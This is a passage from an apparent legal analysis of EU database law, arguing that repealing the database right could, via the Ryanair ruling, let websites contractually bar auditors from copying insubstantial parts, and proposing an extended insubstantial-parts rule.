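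Repeal could even make some audits harder. If the EU abolished the right and changed nothing else, the rule in *Ryanair* could let thousands of European websites forbid auditors from taking even the insubstantial parts they may take today. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the rule on insubstantial parts and extending it to every publicly available database. Website owners would object that they need contracts because they have no other protection, but a rule limited to small samples would still let them prohibit larger-scale copying.
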